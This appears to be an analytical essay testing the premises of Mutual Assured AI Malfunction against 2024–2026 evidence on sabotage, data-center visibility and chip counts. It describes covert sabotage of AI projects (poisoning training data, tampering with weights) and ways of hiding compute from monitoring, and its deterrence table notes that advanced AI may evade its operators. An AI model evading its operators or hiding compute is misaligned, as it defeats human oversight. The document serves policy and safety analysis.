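# Whether events from 2024 to 2026 supported the premises of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

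## The proposal and the premises it rests on

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposed form of deterrence between states that compete to build advanced artificial intelligence. The expectation that rivals would sabotage any attempt to gain dominance through AI before it succeeded should keep every state from trying. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, proposed it in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. Their paper, "Superintelligence Strategy", models MAIM on the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which neither nuclear power strikes first because the other could still retaliate with devastating force.

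MAIM is partly advice to governments and partly a factual claim. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wrote that it "already describes" the situation of the leading AI powers, and that claim can be checked against what those powers do. MAIM assumes that governments can watch each other's frontier projects (efforts by companies or states to build the most capable models of their time), that they can break into or destroy those projects, that the damage would last, and that governments would find a rival's lead intolerable. Between 2024 and 2026, the United States, China and others did and said many things that bear on these assumptions.

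### How the argument runs

The argument starts from superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If a rival state builds it and keeps control of it, that state may gain a strategic monopoly, a lead so large that it could impose its will on all others, including nuclear powers. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argued in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a state with sole access to superhuman scientists and engineers could develop missile defences, drones and cyberweapons faster than anyone could counter them, and might undo nuclear deterrence altogether. If the rival instead loses control of the system, the system itself endangers everybody, including states that had no part in the project.

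So a government watching from outside has no good outcome, and it has reason to be afraid whatever the rival intends. Promises don't help much. In Hendrycks and Khoja's example, Russia would take no comfort from an American assurance of peaceful use. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang conclude that states will disable a threatening project before it matures.

According to "Superintelligence Strategy", states also already have the means to sabotage a rival's AI project. No one can currently defend an above-ground data center against hypersonic missiles. Burying one would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction, raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and make it very hard to cool the machines or add chips later. Insiders and hackers would still be a threat, and a rival could sabotage the site during construction. A state must therefore expect an attack as soon as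 any one rival judges its project an unacceptable risk, so no state can count on completing a bid for dominance. If these premises hold, the result is a stalemate that postpones superintelligence without a treaty.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang take as their test case an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, which the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a body that advises Congress, had proposed. Such a project would gather chips and researchers at a desert compound. They argue that satellites would find it easily, that many of its best researchers would be Chinese nationals, and that Beijing would have strong reason to act before it finished. They consider whether China would attack, whether the United States would pull ahead, and whether the builders would keep control of the AI. They expect extreme escalation in the typical case and the death of everyone in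 the worst.

The proposal depends heavily on an "intelligence recursion", meaning fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems build their successors. AI that assists human researchers does not count. Recursion matters because it could turn a small lead in time into a huge lead in capability. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, written in April 2025 by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, objected that the United States and China had stayed within months of each other and that China could probably steal whatever it failed to build, so a decisive gap would not necessarily open. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that a lead of months is harmless only while research moves at human speed. If thousands of AI systems were doing the research, the leader might reach superintelligence before the follower had copied its previous model.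 The disagreement is about the pace of automated research. If that pace is modest, a rival's lead is an ordinary disadvantage that great powers routinely tolerate, and there is less motive for sabotage.

Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) restates the argument and spells out a step that the original passes over quickly. Between the danger of monopoly and the resort to sabotage, it includes the premise that the major powers understand the danger and are tracking each other's progress closely. The argument depends on this premise, because a government with both reason to fear a project and the means to wreck it won't act if it hasn't noticed the project.

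### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang use "maiming attack" to mean any attack meant to disable or degrade a rival's AI project. They place these attacks on an escalation ladder, an ordered list of hostile steps that begins with espionage. Spies read the work messages of a developer's staff, break into their phones and laptops, and watch the buildings. They suggest that at most companies, a single undiscovered flaw in the iPhone or the messaging program Slack would give spies enough access.

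The next step up from espionage is covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers tamper with the training data or with the model weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. They can also make chips fail more often or degrade a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. The precedent is Stuxnet, the computer worm that covertly damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, so the victim may well blame a bug.

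At the overt-sabotage threshold, the attacker acts openly, deleting code or using cyberattacks to disable a data center or its power plant. The kinetic threshold involves physical attacks on the same targets, although Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think these are probably unnecessary. The highest threshold is wider hostilities, which include large-scale attacks on many data centers and threats against assets unrelated to AI. A state that starts at a low threshold can show its displeasure and leave its rival room to stop. *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis's essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds another reason to escalate gradually, which is that the attacker may not know whether gentler methods work until it has tried them.

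The diagram of the ladder oddly puts theft of model weights above the covert-sabotage threshold, next to the spoiling of training runs, although the paper's own description of covert sabotage mentions only tampering. Theft leaves the victim with the original weights, so its project continues as before. A reader defending the paper in a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's essay argued that states fear the gap in capability, which theft narrows. That is a fair reason for a state to steal, but it makes theft a way of catching up, and the race may speed up when the state that is behind becomes more capable.

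Counting stolen weights as maiming, as one account does, would turn ordinary industrial spying into confirmation of MAIM, even though states would spy whatever they thought about superintelligence. *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney's later review of the debate, leaves theft off its list of maiming attacks. The list starts with cyberattacks on training runs and data centers, followed by hired criminals who cut fibre-optic cables or damage grid connections, assassinations of researchers, missile strikes, tactical nuclear weapons, and finally a high-altitude nuclear explosion whose electromagnetic pulse would ruin electronics across the continental United States. Delaney treats theft as a reason why China might never need to sabotage anything, since a country that can steal the leader's models deep into an intelligence explosion has no decisive gap to fear. Delaney's usage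 is better for judging the evidence, because theft shows that a state gained access but not that it slowed a rival down.

### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

Wildeford and Delaney challenged the analogy with MAD by listing seven features that, in their view, make nuclear deterrence work. They judged that MAIM lacks four of them and may lack the other three. Several of these features depend on red lines, which are actions that a state has signalled will provoke a forceful response.

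| Feature of nuclear deterrence | The case of AI, according to Wildeford and Delaney | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| The red line is plain: a nuclear attack | AI advances by small steps, and no single step compels a response | Lacking |
| Each side sees an attack coming in time | Dispersed or underground projects may stay hidden, and outsiders may misjudge what a visible project can do | Lacking |
| Each side knows who attacked | AI could imitate another state's methods, or attack with no evident operator | Lacking |
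| The ability to retaliate survives a first strike | Nobody knows which defences future AI attacks could break | Uncertain |
| Retaliation almost certainly succeeds | Developers can rebuild data centers or move training elsewhere | Uncertain |
| The weapons rarely escape control | Advanced AI systems may act on their own and evade their operators | Uncertain |
| Both sides understand the situation | Governments do not yet operate on MAIM's principles | Lacking |

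A small piece of algebra shows why retaliation carries so much weight in the nuclear case. *Strategic preemption* models of the kind found in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) give a first strike a probability π of disarming the enemy. Success brings a prize V, failure brings damage D, and the attacker pays a cost I either way. Striking beats waiting only if πV − (1 − π)D − I is greater than zero, so the prize must exceed

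V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

If D is 100 and I is 1, an attacker with an even chance of success needs a prize worth more than 102. With a one-in-ten chance, the prize must be worth more than 910. The required prize grows without limit as a secure retaliatory force drives π towards zero, so fear of disaster holds the attacker back. In the corresponding model of a race to human-level AI, there is no second strike to fear, and a player who waits does not reduce the risk of catastrophe. D therefore drops out of the threshold, and the prospect of disaster, however large, does not deter any player from racing.

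MAIM would have to supply the missing restraint by making a racing state less likely ever to finish. A state that failed would then lose its project, not its cities, and several critics consider that loss too small to deter a state that believes its survival is at stake. Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, wrote in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM "inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD". He argued that peace rested on neither side being able to carry out a successful first strike, whereas MAIM turns the first strike into an institution.

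Hendrycks and Khoja replied to these objections in September 2025, in a publication that Hendrycks edits and his center funds. They gave up most of the analogy with MAD, calling it "pedagogical", and argued that the case for MAIM rests on features of AI itself. They describe MAIM as preemption, in which states disrupt a project because they see it as an imminent threat, without waiting to be attacked. It therefore doesn't require a secure second strike. It doesn't require attribution either, because the risk of sabotage can discourage a project even if the victim can't identify the saboteur. Their model is the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear development.

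The reply succeeds on attribution. Wildeford and Delaney's objection concerned attacks carried out by AI, whereas MAIM concerns attacks on AI projects, as the reader who defended the paper had already pointed out. The reply does much less for the remaining features, and it makes visibility more important than it is under MAD. A state that retaliates responds to an event that has already happened, but a state that preempts has to recognise danger inside someone else's laboratory early enough to act.

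MAIM may not depend on the threat of retaliation, but a state considering sabotage still has to fear it. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Delaney adds that China does not seem able to launch a long-range missile strike that Washington would know to be non-nuclear. China, Russia and the United States all have nuclear weapons, whereas Iran had none with which to retaliate against the United States. Preemption against a weaker state is therefore weak evidence that equally powerful states would preempt each other.

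### A forecast and a recommendation

Wildeford and Delaney complained that they could not tell whether Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang were predicting how states will behave or recommending how they should. The reader who defended the paper conceded that it could have been clearer. In a later review, Delaney separated the two. Descriptive MAIM is the claim that threats or acts of sabotage will stop the United States from developing superintelligence alone. Normative MAIM is the claim that the safest likely path is for the United States and China to advance slowly together under the continuing threat of sabotage, and that people of goodwill should help bring this about.

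To maintain the Mutual Assured AI Malfunction regime, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang urge states to make the escalation ladder common knowledge, build up their cyberattack capabilities so they don't have to use missiles, and put data centers far from cities. They also want states to let inspectors, possibly AIs that reveal only a verdict, distinguish dangerous projects from consumer services. They warn against making facilities harder to attack, citing the 1972 treaty in which Washington and Moscow limited missile defences so that each would stay vulnerable to the other. They don't intend the standoff to last for decades, but to give states a reason to accept verification.

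Events can't settle whether any of this is good advice, because people who agree on every fact may still want opposite policies. Delaney's own lists of recommendations illustrate this. Someone who prefers MAIM to an American race should want AI companies to stop short of the highest grade of security, which withstands the most capable states, so that rivals can still observe their projects and easily sabotage them. Someone who prefers the race should want hardened data centers and a credible promise of severe retaliation. Mazarr wants rivals to combine formal promises not to attack each other's AI projects with dispersal and hardening. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists among its open questions whether strong security for AI projects is bad because it restricts what other countries can see. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if frontier projects became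 very resistant to hackers and insiders, only the threat of missile attack would remain, which would be a dangerously unstable basis for deterrence.

The descriptive claim changed between its two main statements. The March 2025 statement described the default condition as already a kind of deterrence, which stabilized relations between the powers without long negotiations. In September, Hendrycks and Khoja called the default a regime of "unstructured preemption", which their proposals would convert into something more stable. A wave of sabotage against AI laboratories would fit the September description but count against the March one, because deterrence works when nobody has to attack.

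The original proposal has a further condition. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wrote that MAIM and MAD can both describe the current situation "once MAIM is common knowledge". This is a strong requirement, because each government must understand the danger, know that the other understands it, and know that the other knows. A vulnerability deters a government only if its leaders have thought about it. Hendrycks and Khoja say that many analysts in the American security establishment have made the relevant observations, and that we should assume the same of their Chinese counterparts. That is a reasonable guess about analysts, but it is weak evidence about the leaders who would have to order the sabotage. Mazarr's impression was that neither side seemed to be thinking in these terms so far.

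### Delaney's estimate

Delaney also put numbers on the descriptive claim. For simplicity he cast the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur, while allowing that the roles could be reversed and that Russia, which cannot otherwise compete in AI, may have even more reason to attack. He broke the claim into three statements:

- China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence. By this he means that the Communist Party loses power or that China ceases to be a great power. He gives this about 70%.
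- If China expects that, it will take maiming actions, and these will delay American AI development by at least six months. He gives this about 60%.
- If both of those hold, the United States will back down rather than risk a third world war. He again gives about 60%.

The product, 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, is about 0.25. Delaney says he treats the premises as largely independent, but the calculation doesn't require this. The second and third figures are conditional on the premises before them, and conditional probabilities multiply this way whether or not the events are independent. The chance that China, driven by fear of disempowerment, sabotages American AI and delays the United States by six months is therefore 0.7 × 0.6, or about 0.42, rather than 60%. The 0.25 is the chance that this happens and the United States acquiesces.

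That difference reveals an inconsistency in the estimate. Delaney describes his 25% as the chance that these dynamics slow AI by at least six months, yet by his own definition the delay has already happened at the 42% stage. The definition also leaves little room for the outcome that MAIM's proponents most want, in which Washington foresees the sabotage and never races, so Beijing has no reason to attack. Delaney does recognize this possibility, and says that the best American strategy might then be not to race, or at least not visibly.

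His reasons are more useful than his numbers. He expects Chinese awareness of AI's importance to grow a great deal, but doubts that officials will readily accept speculation about total dominance. He thinks even an early superintelligence might fail to neutralise every nuclear weapon, since states can cut their command systems off from outside networks, and dozens of surviving warheads would make domination dangerous. He finds the strategic logic of sabotage strong but the institutional obstacles serious, because strikes on civilian data centers are far outside present norms, though cyberattacks are not. To judge whether the United States would acquiesce, he weighs the public's likely dislike of a major war against the chance that Washington would take the threat for a bluff, since China has issued many final warnings that it did not act on.

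Readers of the review revised the figures substantially in both directions. One gave a 90% chance that Chinese fear would be strong enough to motivate sabotage, 95% to low-level sabotage but only 20% to direct strikes, and 70% to American restraint. Together, these imply about a 60% chance of a regime limited to low-level sabotage. Another reader thought Delaney's opening estimate of 70% was much too high, because elderly party leaders would find the danger outlandish and Chinese technology firms would always assure them that they were only slightly behind. Much of the spread comes from what each person counts as sabotage. Persistent hacking is much closer to what states already do than a missile strike on a data center in Texas would be.

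### Four premises and what would count as evidence

Delaney's scheme is designed for forecasting. Checking the descriptive claim against the record is easier if the claim is divided further, because his statement about Chinese sabotage combines willingness to attack, ability to attack and the length of the resulting delay. MIRI's essay offers a more detailed checklist of seven conditions for successful deterrence: (1) no one can take the unwanted action without crossing the red line; (2) the deterring state can monitor the line; (3) it can communicate the line clearly; (4) its capability is credible; (5) its will is credible; (6) the threatened penalty outweighs the gain; and (7) the other side responds to incentives. Both this list and the original argument rest on four premises about the world.

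Visibility is the premise that rivals can see each other's frontier projects well enough to know when to act. This requires both finding facilities and assessing the models inside them, and a satellite can locate a building without revealing anything about its model. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* emphasizes how quickly a state could build a covert data center, because a world that relies on threats of sabotage requires high visibility into AI infrastructure. Arnold's essay notes that a government may mistake an ordinary expansion of cloud computing for a bid for dominance, or miss an important new architecture. Evidence that a government had correctly judged a rival's model before its release would support the premise, while a major advance that surprised a rival government would weaken it.

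The access and vulnerability premise is that a state can infiltrate or destroy a frontier project if it decides to. Hendrycks and Khoja base it on their view that most laboratories have lax security, data centers are too large and hot to hide underground, and the chip supply chain is fragile. A confirmed intrusion into the systems that train a frontier model, or a strike that disabled a large data center, would support the premise. Repeated failure by a capable state against a defended project would weaken it. Mazarr doubts the premise at the highest levels of escalation because he thinks neither country could hit the hundreds of relevant targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

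A project may be vulnerable to attack and still recover quickly, so lasting delay needs a separate test. Delaney's threshold of six months is convenient but partly arbitrary, as any figure would be, because a six-month delay could be decisive during a recursion and hardly matter five years before one. An attack or accident that halted a leading developer's training for six months would support the premise. The premise would be weaker if a developer lost a major site but resumed training within weeks, using saved copies and other machines.

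The remaining premise, perceived intolerability, is that governments believe they cannot live with a rival's lead in AI. Facts about AI matter here only as officials perceive them, and officials may overestimate or underestimate the threat. A directive or authoritative statement that treats a rival's project as a threat to national survival would support the premise, particularly if the government also prepared to act. The premise would be weaker if a government knowingly sold its rival the computing power for frontier models, because it would not do so if it thought the rival's success would be fatal.

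All four premises could hold and MAIM could still fail as deterrence. Sabotage could be possible without any government being willing to attempt it, and a government could be willing without the prospect of sabotage restraining anyone. Restraint is the hardest of these to observe, because the absence of attacks is equally consistent with deterrence working and with no one having yet seen a reason to attack. Abecassis asked in 2025 why there were no visible threats or acts of sabotage, beyond export controls, aimed at stopping AI progress. Better evidence of restraint would be a project that its owners slowed, moved or opened to inspection, with fear of sabotage among their documented reasons.

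Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang published in March 2025, so what governments did in 2024 can show whether they described the world accurately, but not whether they predicted events well. Later events can test both. They can also test a prediction that Hendrycks and Khoja added in September 2025, that as security officials grasp the implications of superintelligence, norms will shift towards vigilance about its creation and greater acceptance of efforts to disrupt it.

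## Whether each side can see the other's data centers and chips

The physical part of the visibility premise is that a rival can find the data centers behind a frontier project and estimate how many chips they hold. This is easier to check than the rest of the premise because private researchers try to do the same with commercial satellite images and publish their methods. A data center's power supply limits how much computing its owner can do there, but it reveals little about how good the models are.

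### Estimating a site from outside

Epoch AI, a research group in San Francisco, runs the most detailed public effort to find AI data centers, and its *Methodology* explains the procedure. Researchers get a rough location from a company announcement, local news or a social media post, then search satellite images of the area. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites are coarse, but they arrive often enough to show when builders clear the land and put on the roofs. Commercial images at 30 centimetres per pixel show the equipment. Cooling units with fans, a row of diesel backup generators and an electrical substation together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory.

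Cooling is the most useful of these, because nearly all the electricity that chips consume turns into heat that has to leave the building. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. It predicts how much heat a unit can remove from its type, its floor area, and the number and width of its fans. The power that reaches the computers, called IT power, is then

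IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead,

where the overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. At a Google site in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW), almost exactly what the water flow in a permit implied. Product specifications suggest that the model could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. In practice, its predictions have fallen between 77% and 118% of the reference values available. Misidentifying the equipment is a bigger danger. Epoch AI first took the condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for evaporative cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts (GW), an unrealistic figure for a building of that size.

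Permit applications can also reveal details about American data centers. Developers normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application may include blueprints, the address and the owner's name. Some companies also publish a site's power capacity and chip count, as Crusoe, a data center developer, did for OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas.

### From megawatts to chips at Abilene

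Epoch AI has six sources for Abilene's power capacity, which put each building between 139 and 190 MW, and it settled on 147 MW. That figure includes cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI's default for sites outside the most efficient cloud companies is that total power is 1.4 times IT power, so

147 MW ÷ 1.4 = 105 MW of IT power.

Nvidia rates each Blackwell chip in servers of this kind at about 1.2 kilowatts (kW). The chip also needs processors, memory and networking around it, and Epoch AI's multiplier for all of that is 1.74. Each chip therefore accounts for about 2.1 kW, and

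105,000 kW ÷ 2.1 kW ≈ 50,000 chips per building.

The lowest and highest power figures would give about 47,000 and 65,000.

Epoch AI listed 824 MW of IT power for the whole campus in late 2026, or about 390,000 chips by the same arithmetic. Researchers usually convert such counts into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia's older H100 chips that would match the performance. A Blackwell chip is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so the campus has just under a million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's own figure is 1,019,000.

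Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Applied to Abilene's total, that range would run from about 280,000 to 550,000 chips, not counting any error about which chips are inside. That would be accurate enough for an attacker choosing a target, but not for a government trying to work out whether its rival had pulled ahead by a third.

### What the public trackers had found

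Public tracking of AI data centers expanded quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* announced a tracker in November 2025 that covered 13 American sites. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* put their share at 15% of the AI computing power that chipmakers had delivered worldwide. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) put the tracker's share at about 27% in July 2026, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put it at 44% across 86 sites in September. By 3 December, Epoch AI's estimate was 46%, with a wide 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

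Much of what is missing from Epoch AI's data probably isn't hidden. Epoch AI starts with the largest sites and leaves out most that opened before 2024. It warns that the many sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant total. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips without obvious cooling fans outside, so the cooling model doesn't work on them.

The largest data centers matter most for sabotage, and the United States is very exposed there. The five largest by computing power are all American, and Epoch AI publishes the owner, location and estimated capacity of each. It often can't identify who uses them, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent from companies such as Oracle and Amazon, and the arrangement for a given building is often secret. A rival that wanted to stop one developer would have to learn which buildings that developer used.

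China's sites took more investigation. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, examined a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. Satellite images showed four finished buildings with dense cooling equipment, enough for 286 MW of IT power. They checked which buildings were running by looking for water vapour above the cooling towers and coloured ghost images around the fans, a sign that the blades were turning. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* dates the first land clearing to October 2023 and the first working building to June 2025. For another building, it relies on a local government notice about a completion filing.

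Cottier and Bye had no chip count from Huawei, so they inferred one from its sales, assuming that chips go into service four months after sale. They estimated that the three buildings already operating contain about 113,000 Huawei-designed Ascend chips, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

A broad search of China's main data-center hubs found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* lists one at 123,000 H100-equivalents and says the chips are "possibly" owned and used by ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Press reports are the main evidence for a third very large site, which is still planned. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* relays a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, of a site of roughly one gigawatt. DeepSeek, a Chinese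 developer, has not confirmed it.

The largest American site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 14 times Horinger's computing power. It is much more likely that China has no comparable site than that the searchers missed one, because a site that size would account for between a quarter and two-fifths of China's total computing power by recent estimates, including what it rents abroad.

Some of the gap in public knowledge comes from lack of effort. In September 2026, SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the chip industry, published *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026). The report notes that published estimates of China's data-center capacity differed by a factor of 15. Its own building-by-building survey covers more than 1,000 facilities and over 24 GW of capacity, compared with 56 GW in the United States. Both totals include ordinary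 data centers as well as AI sites. If one company could do this largely from Chinese-language sources, a government agency presumably could too.

### How many chips China has

In 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gave two estimates of China's computing power, made by colleagues who didn't share their numbers until both had finished. One colleague added up the computing power from chip shipments, reported smuggling, domestic production and access to Western cloud services, and reached about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. The other calculated how much computing China's AI users would need and reached 2.8 million. The article acknowledged that both estimates might be wrong in ways that happened to cancel out.

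ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade report, relates that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, arrived at 4.6 million in October 2026 and forecast 8.8 million for 2027. The 4.6 million figure is 1.7 times the lower estimate, though growth during the year may explain part of the difference. According to ServerNews' *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году* (2026), China's industry ministry counted 2,185 exaflops of AI computing at the end of June. An exaflop is a billion billion operations per second. The ministry's count doesn't settle which estimate is right, since it would equal about 1.1 million H100s if the ministry counted 8-bit operations and about 2.2 million if it counted 16-bit ones.

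Some parts of the estimated total for China's chips are much more uncertain than others. Chips that Chinese companies bought legally before the United States tightened its export rules are among the better documented. Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 specifically for China, which makes those sales easier to count, but it sold the A100 globally, and ChinaTalk had to guess China's share for its supply estimate.

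Outsiders can also estimate China's domestic chip production fairly well. Epoch AI's estimates, which Cottier and Bye used, put Huawei's sales by the end of March 2026 at 907,000 Ascend 910C chips and 600,000 of the older 910B. A 910C is equivalent to about 0.76 of an H100. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expected Huawei to produce about one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory packaged with AI chips. Epoch AI calculated that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would be about 11% of Nvidia's. Analysts in Washington can therefore estimate an upper limit on Chinese production without knowing where every chip goes.

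Smuggling is much harder to measure. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, or roughly a third of China's total at the time. One clue is that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Customs records like these may show that chips crossed a border, but they don't show which building the chips ended up in.

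Chinese companies also rent computing power abroad. The Institute for Progress estimated this at about one million H100-equivalents in 2026 and expected 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The data center owners can see who signs the rental contract, but not always who the signer is acting for. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, November 2026) reported that Nvidia's overseas partners faced a quota of 51% non-Chinese customers. Renting abroad complicates MAIM because a state that wanted to destroy this part of a Chinese project would have to attack a data center in Malaysia or another third country, although Washington might be able to press the owner to cancel the lease.

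### Whose view is better

Public information reveals more about American computing power to China than about Chinese computing power to the United States. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that five American companies own over 70% of the world's AI computing power, and all five report to shareholders. OpenAI has also disclosed the total power of its computing fleet, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* gives as 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 and 1.9 GW two years later. ByteDance, by contrast, is private and rents nearly all of its data-center space. Everlyn and colleagues estimate that it occupies about a fifth of China's delivered data-center capacity. The United States also has less time to notice a Chinese project during construction, because Chinese builders routinely deliver 100 MW facilities in under a year.

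This imbalance weakens MAIM less than it might seem. The United States has the larger projects, so China's ability to observe them matters most, and the evidence for that ability is strongest. Even Iran, whose space capabilities are far weaker than China's, publicly identified the site of the Stargate campus in the United Arab Emirates.

Intelligence services can see at least as much as Epoch AI does, because they can buy the same images. They also have informants, intercepted communications and better sensors. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rated visual and infrared satellite monitoring as highly feasible within a year, and said that geophysical methods for detecting underground construction were already in use. It also said that satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from others.

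Outsiders cannot tell how much more classified collection reveals. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, concede that the smallest facility an agency could find by combining all its methods is hard to estimate from public information. Good satellites also do not prove that either government has used them to map all of the other's data centers, knows which developer uses which building, or has shown the results to the leaders who would order an attack.

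### Whether a large project could hide

The leading data centers of 2026 were far too big to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect facilities above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100s. One automated classifier found every facility above that size in its sample and missed the four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, so it looks unremarkable from above.

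Those limits assume that nobody is trying to hide data centers. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult. Colossus 2 has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, so the largest site in that range would have less than a tenth of Colossus 2's computing power.

Even 10,000 H100s, the bottom of that range, would perform about 7 × 10²⁵ operations in a hundred days if they ran at 40% of their peak speed. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman 2026) cites a similar figure, estimated by Epoch AI, for the training of GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of 2025. A secret site could therefore probably repeat a training run from the year before. It would struggle to match the leaders' experiments or to run huge numbers of AI researchers at once, and an intelligence recursion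 would probably need a lot of computing for both.

Splitting a training run among many small sites is another way to avoid detection. Rahman finds that this is feasible for smaller runs, but that efficiency falls sharply as the scale grows. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls it "unclear" whether such methods can keep up with the frontier, and warns that physical detectability could erode within a decade. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that whistleblowers and the tracking of chips from owner to owner could still expose a project split into small clusters.

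A buried data center is hidden from view, but it still has to release heat, and the excavation may attract attention. Putting it underwater would solve the cooling problem. But when *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) discussed the idea, it was still unclear whether underwater sites could work at the scale of frontier training, and nobody had seriously investigated how easy they would be to detect.

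A hidden project also needs chips whose absence nobody would notice. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that much of the remainder is traceable too, which would leave on the order of a million unaccounted for. They treat that as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The bound is loose because a million chips would be enough for one of the largest data centers in the world, but a cluster that size would need far more power and cooling than anyone knows how to hide.

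## Whether each side can see what the other's models can do

A government that has found its rival's data centers still has to judge what the models inside can do and how quickly they are improving. MAIM depends on that judgement because the activity it most aims to deter is a way of doing research, and a data center can look the same before and after the research changes. *An algorithmic loosening of the atomic screw*, a Modern War Institute essay on AI and nuclear deterrence, uses the term "threshold observability" in disputing the common assumption that great powers will recognise the critical point before superintelligence arrives.

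### Arnold's four problems

Arnold argues against the assumption in more detail in his AI Frontiers essay. He distinguishes false positives, which lead a government to sabotage a harmless project and invite retaliation, from false negatives, which let the rival reach superintelligence unopposed.

A government can't reduce both errors just by changing how suspicious it is, and the stakes give it a reason to accept more false positives. Suppose an attack would certainly stop the project and would provoke retaliation that does the attacker harm F, whether or not the suspicion was right. If missing a real bid for dominance would do harm L, attacking does less expected harm than waiting whenever the probability of a real bid exceeds F/L. If L is ten times F, any probability above one in ten is enough. Arnold adds that leaders who think the other side believes them close to superintelligence will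 expect an attack, which gives them a reason to strike first.

He gives four reasons to expect such errors:

- **Poor proxies.** Chips, computing power and data centers are the easiest things to watch, but progress also comes from new algorithms, new model architectures and ways of learning more from less data.
- **Rapid progress.** A laboratory might make a breakthrough and use it before anyone outside has understood what happened.
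- **Decentralised development.** Arnold counted at least a dozen American laboratories building frontier models, with several more in Europe, and many of them work at more than one site.
- **Espionage that itself escalates.** A spy who can see how far a project has got can often copy its work too, so the victim can't easily tell monitoring from theft. A state that fears sabotage also has reason to spread false information that understates its progress.

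Later evidence supports the point about speed. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, with the acceleration starting in April 2024. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, estimates that the company made at least half a year's normal progress in two months. At that pace, an intelligence assessment that took a year to complete would be badly out of date.

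Decentralisation looks like a less serious problem than Arnold feared, at least on the American side. *The Epoch Brief* reported in October that models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on the same index, with Google close behind (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). A rival watching for the first intelligence recursion could concentrate on those three companies.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but reply that any race to superintelligence would carry these hazards even without MAIM, and that the MAIM proposal at least includes inspections and clearer communication. They also say most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would leave rivals time to act.

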